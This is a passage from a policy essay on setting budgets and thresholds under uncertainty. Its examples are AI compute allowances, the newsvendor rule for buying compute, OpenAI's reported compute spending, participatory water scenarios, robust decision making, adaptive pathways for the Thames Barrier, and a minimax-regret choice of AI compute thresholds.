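An allowance suits a harm that adds up, as warming does with carbon emissions. Electricity use adds up too, so a government could decide how much electricity to spare for AI over ten years and divide that by the electricity each operation takes to get a compute allowance. The danger from one extremely capable model does not add up across training runs. A hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP but do not produce the same model, so an allowance meant to prevent such a model also needs a cap on each run.

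Once the government has fixed the allowance, the growth of use determines how long it lasts. Suppose the country uses *R* a year now and its use grows by a factor of *g* each year, so that after *t* years the yearly rate is *Rg*ᵗ. Adding up all use from now until year *T* gives *R*(*g*ᵀ − 1)/ln *g*. The allowance *B* runs out when this total equals *B*, which happens after

*T* = ln(1 + *B* ln *g*/*R*)/ln *g*

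years. If use is flat, *T* is simply *B*/*R*. The table applies this to two allowances, measured in years' worth of present use.

| Yearly change in use | 10 years' worth lasts | 20 years' worth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10 percent | For ever | For ever |
| Stays flat | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubles | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Grows fivefold | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

A larger allowance lasts only a little longer when use is growing fast. Doubling the allowance adds 11 months if use doubles every year, and about five months if use grows fivefold every year. If use falls by 10 percent a year, all future use totals about nine and a half years at the current rate, so even the smaller allowance never runs out.

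A backcaster can set the size of the compute allowance without knowing the growth trend, but cannot tell companies when it will run out. A government that expects the allowance to last ten years may find companies asking for more before the next election.

A planner working forward chooses the period first, then sets an allowance large enough for the use she expects. To last five years, the allowance must cover 45 years of use at the present rate if use doubles each year, and about 1,940 years if it grows fivefold each year. She knows when the allowance should run out, but its size depends almost entirely on her forecast. If she accommodates whatever growth she expects, it is hard to see what the allowance prevents.

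A regulator can avoid most of this by granting the allowance in small portions. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips with a built-in meter. A regulator would license a set amount of training or use, and the owner would need new permission when it ran out. A month's allowance at the present rate would still last about 29 days if use were growing fivefold a year, so the regulator hardly needs a forecast. But she has to decide every month whether to grant more, and a company partway through a long training run cannot be sure of finishing it.

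### How much compute to buy

When the budget is a provision, the planner weighs the cost of having too little against the cost of having too much. Suppose a public laboratory must order compute for the next three years and has written three scenarios, in which it needs 10, 25 or 60 units. If it runs short, it must rent at the last minute, so each missing unit costs three times as much as an idle one.

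Suppose the laboratory has settled on an order and is considering one more unit. If demand turns out higher than the order, the extra unit saves 3. Otherwise it wastes 1. The unit is worth buying as long as the chance of a shortage is above one in four, so the laboratory should stop when its order is enough in 75 percent of cases. In general,

best percentile = cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of excess)

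Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must choose how many papers to buy before she knows how many people will want one.

The table shows the expected loss from each order under two sets of weights, with a loss of 1 for each idle unit and 3 for each missing unit.

| Order | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 43.5 | 73.5 |
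| 25 units | 28.5 | 46.5 |
| 60 units | 35.5 | 25.5 |

The two columns use the same scenarios with different weights. With the first weights, 25 units are enough in 80 percent of cases, so the laboratory should order 25. With the second, 25 units are enough in only 60 percent of cases, so it should order 60. The best order jumps from 25 to 60 when the weight on the highest scenario passes 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the two orders have the same expected cost, so if colleagues disagree about whether the weight is 0.24 or 0.26, their choice of order makes little difference to the expected cost.

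Under this rule, people who pick a percentile by habit are also assuming how the cost of a shortage compares with the cost of a surplus. The town that wanted a reservoir large enough for nine futures out of ten was acting as though a missing cubic metre cost nine times as much as an idle one, which may have been right, though nobody had asked whether it was.

A backcaster would start from a list of tasks. Suppose a government institute must test 20 AI models a year, with 50 safety tests per model and 2,000 chip-hours per test. It needs 2 million chip-hours a year, or about 230 chips running day and night. The calculation doesn't require a forecast of AI demand, and the institute can defend every factor to its treasury. If the treasury halves the budget, everyone can see that half the tests will be lost.

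Trends can still affect the backcast by changing the number of models or the compute each test needs. If the law requires a test of every new model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the institute might have to test 48 models in 2028, going by Kumar and Manning's medians, and would need 4.8 million chip-hours. If newer models generate ten times as much reasoning before they answer, each test may take ten times as much compute. The backcast is more reliable than the scenarios only while somebody controls the workload, as an institute does when it can decide to test 20 models. A company that has to serve every customer who turns up lacks that control.

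How early a planner must order compute also matters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buyers can often rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately, which is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. An investment of about $300 billion may require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Suppose a planner expects demand to double each year, but it triples. If she orders three months ahead, she will have about 10 percent too little compute. If she orders four to five years ahead, demand will be five to eight times what she planned for. A small laboratory should therefore be willing to pay extra for compute it can rent late, while the largest AI companies have to forecast demand years ahead.

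### OpenAI's moving plan

OpenAI, one of those companies, planned in early 2026 to spend around $600 billion on compute through 2030. In July, Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported a projection of about $750 billion, citing one person with knowledge of it. Hess (2026) reported the same increase in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In September, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of $856 billion from a presentation dated July, 43 percent above the figure the company had given investors in February.

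OpenAI may not have revised its plan twice, since the $750 billion report and the presentation date from the same month. The two figures may also count different things. The $750 billion is for cloud spending, whereas the $856 billion is for computing resources and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, which relays a Financial Times report on the presentation. All the figures are in dollars, so they can rise with the price of chips even if the amount of compute stays the same.

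Mint attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. That explains where the compute will come from, but not how much demand OpenAI expects or how likely it considers each level of demand, so outsiders cannot tell which percentile of demand the company is buying for. The same report mentions tension over this spending between the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Under the newsvendor rule, two executives who accept the same forecast can still want very different amounts of compute if one worries more about turning customers away and the other about paying for idle data centres.

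The presentation compares the compute bill with expected sales. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and to total $840 billion over the period. After paying for compute and $262 billion of other spending, the company would have paid out $278 billion more than it took in. This assumes that revenue grows by about 77 percent a year on average. If it grew by 60 percent, it would total roughly $570 billion, and compute alone would cost almost $290 billion more than that. If a company bases its compute budget on expected demand and the forecast is too high, it will have committed to too much compute and will have less revenue to pay for it.

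OpenAI can revise its planned compute spending as often as its investors and suppliers allow. Suppose a regulator had set February's figure of $600 billion as the company's legal limit through 2030. By July, that limit would have covered only 70 percent of the company's planned spending. The regulator might have welcomed the restraint, but the limit would have been based on a company's sales forecast, not on a judgement about harm.

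The latest figure is lower. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that on 9 November Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that OpenAI's disclosed compute deals would cost $614 billion through 2030. This does not show that OpenAI has cut its plan, because Moerdler counted only disclosed deals. He assumed that all of them would run on schedule, although delays and cancellations could reduce or postpone the spending. He expects the yearly bill to peak at $184 billion in 2031, a year after OpenAI's projections end. If his estimate and the July presentation are both right, about $240 billion of the planned spending lies outside the disclosed deals. OpenAI may be able to drop much of that if demand disappoints, but it would have to renegotiate the disclosed deals to cut the rest.

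## Can the two methods be combined?

Backcasting starts from a clear outcome but usually assumes only one set of future conditions. Driving-force scenarios cover several, but the planner must still choose among the numbers they produce. The obvious way to combine the methods is to choose one outcome, work back from it in each scenario, and keep the actions common to all of them.

### One outcome in four futures

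Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, describe how they combined the two methods in SCENES, a European research project on the future of fresh water up to 2050. The participants first wrote four scenarios. In Economy First, global markets decide most things, and in Policy Rules, the EU leads with laws and programmes. In Fortress Europe, a series of crises drives the EU to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency. In Sustainability Eventually, people slowly turn to a greener and more local way of life. From then on, the participants had to treat the scenarios as fixed, so they could not change a scenario to make a plan work.

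The whole group then agreed on an outcome for 2050 and split into one team per scenario. Each team listed the obstacles and opportunities that its scenario created, set milestones between 2050 and the present, and added the actions needed to reach them. Finally, the teams compared their timelines and marked an action as "robust" if it appeared or would work in all of them. For example, in a region that wants enough water for its farms, the Economy First team might rely on water prices and the Fortress Europe team on rationing. If every team also needs to repair leaking irrigation channels, the region can start those repairs now.

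*Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies* (Van Vliet and Kok, 2015) tested the method in ten case studies, nine local and one covering the Baltic region. In one- or two-day workshops, groups of about 15 to 20 people produced some 500 actions and 350 milestones, which the organisers condensed into 130 strategies. They counted 59 strategies as robust, between 2 and 12 per case. None was robust in all ten cases, which is unsurprising because some regions were short of water and others had too much pollution.

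On average, 88 percent of participants rated the workshops 4 or 5 out of 5, and 69 percent found the results directly useful for planning their river basin. These ratings come from six of the ten cases, and participants gave them immediately after the workshop, before anyone had tried to carry out a strategy. They show that the method is practicable, but like most of the evidence on scenarios, they don't show whether the plans were good. The teams had no time to settle who would do what, or what it would cost.

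Two of the local groups worked back from their outcome in only one scenario, Sustainability Eventually, because they were short of time and considered it the only future worth having. One group at least discussed afterwards whether its strategies would work in the other three scenarios. The other did not, so it produced an ordinary backcast based on favourable conditions.

At Lake Peipsi, on Estonia's eastern border, workshop participants wanted to bring the average phosphorus concentration below 0.04 milligrams per litre, because phosphorus causes excessive algal growth. They could not find a path to that limit. Like an empty corridor in climate planning, this result suggests that planners may have to accept a dirtier lake or consider harsher measures. It is weaker evidence than an empty corridor, though, because the participants may have missed a path, whereas a model can show that none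 exists within its assumptions.

Less precise outcomes caused the opposite problem. The panel that worked on Europe as a whole chose "sustainable management, supply and use of water", and each team then adjusted it to suit its scenario. The Economy First team wanted sustainable water as long as economic interests came first, and the Fortress Europe team put security first. The four teams therefore worked back from four different outcomes, so an action they all chose would not necessarily achieve the original one. A numerical outcome such as 0.04 milligrams per litre is much harder to reinterpret.

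The actions that recur also tend to be vague. Kok and colleagues found 15 robust elements among the European panel's 172 actions and milestones. All four teams mentioned one of these, raising public awareness, but they disagreed about when this should happen, who should do it and for what purpose. All four also listed lack of money as an obstacle. Taxes, subsidies and investment programmes were robust in six of the ten case studies, though the exact mechanism differed from place to place. The European panel was more critical of the backcasts and the robust strategies than of the scenarios.

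Keeping only the actions that recur on every timeline also discards insurance against particular futures. A flood wall that a region needs in only one of four futures will not appear on every timeline, yet it may be the most valuable action on any of them. In a Swedish exercise that van Vliet and Kok cite, most of the proposed actions would have worked only in the two scenarios with strong government regulation, so planners who kept only the robust ones would have had few left.

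The main difficulty in setting a threshold or a budget is that different scenarios rarely lead to the same number. The town in the earlier examples needs 0, 3, 5 or 8 million cubic metres of storage, depending on the scenario, and comparing timelines cannot reconcile these figures. The town needs a way to test a candidate number against all the scenarios at once.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making provides such a test. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it for problems of deep uncertainty. Planners take a candidate plan and search for the futures in which it fails. Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021), in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty*, divide the work into five stages, which the town could follow like this:

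1. The town's council, engineers and residents agree on goals, ways to measure them, the options available and the uncertainties. They decide that a plan fails if the town runs short in a bad year. Their candidate is a reservoir of 5 million cubic metres. They do not know whether yearly demand in 2050 will be 9 or 14 million, or whether the river will supply 9 million or only 6 million.
2. A computer tries the candidate in a large number of futures. If it spreads 1,000 of them evenly over these ranges, the reservoir is too small in about 300.
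3. The engineers look for what the failures have in common. All of them have demand above 11 million and a river that has shrunk. The town is therefore safe as long as demand stays below 11 million, even if the river falls to 6 million.
4. The participants weigh the options against one another. Mending the pipes would save 1 million cubic metres a year and cut the failures from 300 to about 130, while a larger reservoir would prevent them all but might stand half empty.
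5. The council turns the preferred combination into a policy, and goes back to an earlier stage if nobody likes the result.

The useful result is the figure of 11 million. The 300 failures in 1,000 futures do not mean that the reservoir has a 30 percent chance of being too small, because nobody claims that the futures are equally likely. Unlike in Shell's procedure, the analysis produces the scenario, which describes the conditions under which the plan fails. This partly answers the complaint that two axes leave out most of the uncertainty, since a computer can vary ten forces as easily as two.

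The procedure already uses much of both methods. Participants choose an outcome first, as in backcasting, and the futures vary with forces outside the town's control, as in driving-force scenarios.

Workman and colleagues want climate policy to use robust decision making instead of optimisation. Governments base much of their view of what is feasible on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land and climate. These models typically calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit, often as if the future were known. The results rely heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means burning plants for energy and burying the CO₂. Workman and colleagues argue that this reliance reflects how the models are built as much as the merits of the technology, because optimising favours the options modellers can describe most precisely. Policymakers then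 treat the results as evidence that the target is achievable.

In the alternative they propose, analysts would put together several portfolios of measures, some with a lot of carbon removal and some with little. They would test each in many futures, including some in which carbon storage never works on a large scale. A portfolio that relied on carbon storage would fail in those futures, and the participants would have to find another way to supply clean power on demand or deal with the last emissions from industry. The integrated models would still be useful for running the tests but would no longer be used to choose the plan.

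A defender of optimisation could say that modellers can already rerun their models without carbon removal, as Bossy and colleagues did. Workman and colleagues argue, however, that modellers run few such checks, that policymakers often have to run them afterwards, and that the goals and constraints of an optimising model contain hidden value judgements. They make a strong case against treating a single cheapest path as a plan. Their case for the alternative is weaker because they describe it but do not carry it out, so there is no robust portfolio to compare with an optimised one.

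They acknowledge that the process may take more time and money than producing new model scenarios, but consider this justified by the stakes. The process also doesn't correct errors in the model itself, which affect every run in the same way. The results depend on the range of futures considered, too. If the town's engineers had allowed for a demand of 20 million, the reservoir of 5 million would have failed far more often, and if people keep widening the range, eventually no affordable plan will pass.

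### Adaptive pathways

A planner who can find no plan that works in every future can choose one that works for now and prepare to change it. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for doing this, dynamic adaptive policy pathways. It has ten steps:

- Planners describe the present situation, their objectives and the main uncertainties, and then use driving-force scenarios to see where the present policy will fall short (steps 1 and 2).
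- They list possible actions and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, meaning the point at which it no longer meets the objective (steps 3 and 4).
- They connect the actions into pathways, so that when one expires another can take over, and choose the pathways they prefer (steps 5 and 6).
- They prepare contingency measures, write the plan, evaluate it, and monitor the signposts that tell them when to switch (steps 7 to 10).

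A measure reaches its sell-by date when conditions have changed too much for it to work. A sea wall, for example, may be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, whether that happens in 2060 or 2090. A scenario is needed only to estimate the year. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore still agree on the plan.

The trigger has to come earlier than the sell-by point, because the next action takes time:

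trigger = sell-by point − rate of change × lead time

Suppose a town needs a new wall by the time the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and the wall takes 20 years to plan and build. The town has to start when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres if the rate is 1 centimetre a year, or by 10 centimetres if the rate is 2. An adaptive plan therefore still needs a forecast, but only for the lead time.

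### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used this approach since 2012. Its tidal defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that has spanned the river since the early 1980s. The defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of property, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) by the Environment Agency, the government body responsible for the plan.

The Environment Agency watches ten signposts, including the sea level, river flows and the number of people in the floodplain. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that it compares the sea level with current projections to judge when it will have to raise the walls and when it will need a major structure such as a new barrier. Under its *Aims and objectives*, the agency reviews the signposts every five years and updates the plan at least every ten. It has kept to that cycle so far, with reviews in 2016 and 2021 and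 a third whose summary appeared in August 2026.

The 2021 review found that the sea was rising faster than before and that the defences were wearing out sooner because of climate change, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*. In the higher of the climate scenarios it used, the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 (University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021)). The agency then changed its dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the two most important changes:

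| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or follow the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

All the options for the Barrier remain open until the decision, and the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules the chosen one to be in place by 2070. The agency did not have to predict in 2012 how fast the sea would rise, and it moved the deadlines once it had better evidence, as an adaptive plan is supposed to allow.

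But how often the Barrier closes may be a more important signpost than sea level. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the agency's own guidance is that it should not close the Barrier more than 50 times a year, and that the Barrier could fail if 50 closures became normal. It closed the gates 4 times in the 1980s and 35 times in the 1990s. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Barrier might have to be replaced up to 20 years earlier than planned (РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026)). Another Russian summary of the report, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, gives the new dates as 2050 to 2060. Unnamed officials said that frequent use had worn the gates and interfered with repairs. The Barrier had closed 50 times in 2013–14, and closures could reach 50 every year by 2035.

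If these reports are right, the trigger will come too late. The published plan allows 30 years between the decision in 2040 and a finished replacement in 2070. With the same lead time, a replacement in 2050 to 2060 would have required a decision between 2020 and 2030. The agency might build faster, and the officials' dates are not official policy. But if 50 closures a year is the limit and the Barrier reaches it in 2035, closures will exceed the limit for at least 15 years.

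A lack of money can also delay an adaptive plan. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the whole plan at an estimated £16 billion, and reaching a trigger does not oblige anyone to provide the money.

### A compute threshold in three futures

The same combination can produce a compute threshold for AI. The regulator's colleague works back from an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 a year, the threshold in two years must be 1.1 × 10²⁵, 2.8 × 10²⁴ or 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively.

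To choose among them, he has to decide how bad each kind of error is. He assigns a penalty of 1 for each factor of ten by which a threshold is too low, and 3 for each factor of ten by which it is too high, because he considers unreported dangerous models three times as bad as needless reports. These weights are invented for illustration. The right threshold for each future has a penalty of zero in that future, so the penalty for an error is also its regret.

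| Threshold chosen, in FLOP | Regret if efficiency grows 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 1.81 | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 9 × 10²³ | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.45 |

The threshold with the smallest worst regret is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which does not match any of the three futures. At that threshold, the regret from being too low in the slowest future equals the regret from being too high in the fastest. Setting the threshold for the middle future, as many planners would have done, more than doubles the worst regret.

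The result follows from a short formula. If the highest and lowest required thresholds are *D* factors of ten apart, and an error of one factor of ten costs *u* when the threshold is too low and *o* when it is too high, then

smallest worst regret = *D* × *uo*/(*u* + *o*)

The best threshold lies a fraction *u*/(*u* + *o*) of the way up from the lowest value, measured in factors of ten. Here *D* is 1.45, so the regret is 1.45 × 3/4, or 1.09, and the threshold is a quarter of the way up. (The newsvendor rule for buying compute uses a similar ratio of costs, but applies it to probabilities.)

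*D* grows in proportion to time, because the three futures start from the same point and move apart. If the colleague reviews his threshold after one year instead of two, *D* and the worst regret both halve, and the worst regret falls to 0.55. He would set the threshold at about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first year. At the review, he would measure how much efficiency had improved and recalculate the threshold from there. The worst regret for the second year would again be 0.55.

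This gain depends on being able to measure efficiency at the review, and researchers disagree about how much efficiency grew even in past years. If the colleague learns nothing in the first year, he is no better off than if he had set the number for two years.

He might also have left out a future. Adding the highest published estimate, a factor of 60 a year, would lower the best two-year threshold to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure, and raise the worst regret to 1.95. Only the two extreme futures affect the answer, so the threshold depends largely on someone's judgment of which extremes are plausible.

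A Bayesian would object that nobody with a definite opinion would choose 9 × 10²³. With these costs, someone who gives the sixteenfold future more than a one in four chance should choose 3.9 × 10²³. Someone who gives it less should choose 2.8 × 10²⁴, or an even higher threshold if they are confident that efficiency will grow only threefold. This is a good argument against using regret when people agree on a probability. A regulator whose advisers fall on both sides of one in four can still use 9 × 10²³ as a compromise, because it limits how bad a choice either group can consider it.

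### What should the triggers be?

The colleague reviews the threshold every year. He could instead review it whenever a signpost passes a certain value, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends for AI policy more generally. That survey examines forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Large language models drafted most of the text, and its authors, researchers at RAND, directed, checked and revised it.

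The review advises governments to use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than to optimise a plan around one predicted date. It notes that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. It recommends that governments write contingency plans for an early arrival of AGI and set clear triggers for reassessing them. Two examples it suggests are AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

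These triggers are concrete, but regulators would have trouble observing them. Until November 2026, METR's tasks were too short to show whether a model could manage a project of several weeks, and only AI companies can see how much of their research is automated. Sarma and colleagues ask the companies to develop a standard way to track this. They recognise that each company may hesitate to publish such figures if its competitors don't, and suggest that industry agreements or government action might be needed.

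Different policies also need different triggers. A government should base security measures on what a model has been shown to do, even before its developer releases it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. It can base help for workers on job losses and wage changes, which appear more slowly, but it has to prepare the unemployment insurance and retraining in advance because they take years to set up. According to the review, research funding and training need no trigger and should continue regardless of the forecasts. On this view, the colleague's reporting threshold belongs with the security measures and should change when tests show a new danger.

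The review warns against "trip wires" that set off a particular response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to define a capability in advance, argue about its significance when it arrives, and cannot foresee what the right response will be. A government can still follow the advice to set concrete triggers, as long as a trigger commits it to reopening a question and not to a particular answer.

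Promising only to reassess is sensible for broad strategy, where the options are hard to list beforehand, but less convincing for a single number. That past milestones failed to change policy could equally be a reason for stronger commitments, since a government that only promises to reassess can reassess and do nothing. A regulator who has written down how her threshold depends on efficiency knows what to do when the efficiency estimate changes, and could let the formula apply unless somebody gives a reason to override it.

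How early the triggers should come depends on which mistake is worse. The argument for acting early, set out by Sarma and colleagues, is that missing a dangerous capability could cause severe harm, while test laboratories and trained staff remain useful even if AGI takes until 2050. The argument against is that premature rules favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody will be able to count the research that never happens. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. This agrees with the direction of the colleague's weights, but nothing in the review shows that the ratio should be three to one.

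### The costs of changing the number

Companies have a reason to lobby whenever a regulator reviews a threshold or budget, and they usually have more at stake than the public does. In the example, it takes little pressure to cancel the benefit of the review. If lobbying leaves the threshold 1.5 times higher than it should be, the worst regret of a one-year threshold rises from 0.55 to 1.07, almost the 1.09 that the colleague would have had without the review. Lobbyists can also influence a two-year threshold, but they get only half as many chances.

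Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to plan. A developer may begin a training run when the threshold is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and find that the threshold has dropped before the model is ready, so the law now covers it. The regulator can give notice of each change, but each threshold then has to last longer. With yearly reviews and six months' notice, a threshold must last up to 18 months, and the worst regret rises from 0.55 to 0.82.

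A formula in the law would reduce both problems. Companies could roughly predict the threshold, and lobbyists would have to attack the measurement instead of the number. But the formula would still apply after the measure behind it had stopped working. If the law had tied the threshold to a set of tests that models had since mastered, efficiency would appear to have stopped improving, and the threshold would stay too high. The regulator could let officials override the formula, but lobbyists could then push for overrides. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to publish their reasons and to let an override expire after a few months unless the legislature confirms it.

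Late triggers are probably the most serious problem for AI, because lead time matters more when change is fast. Suppose a regulator needs six months to change a rule. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a fixed amount of training compute will provide about 1.7 times as much effective compute by the time the new rule applies. If efficiency grows sixteenfold a year, it will provide four times as much. To be safe in the faster case, the regulator has to start when developers are at a quarter of the dangerous level. No model will have shown the danger by then, so companies will say, correctly, that existing models give no evidence of it.
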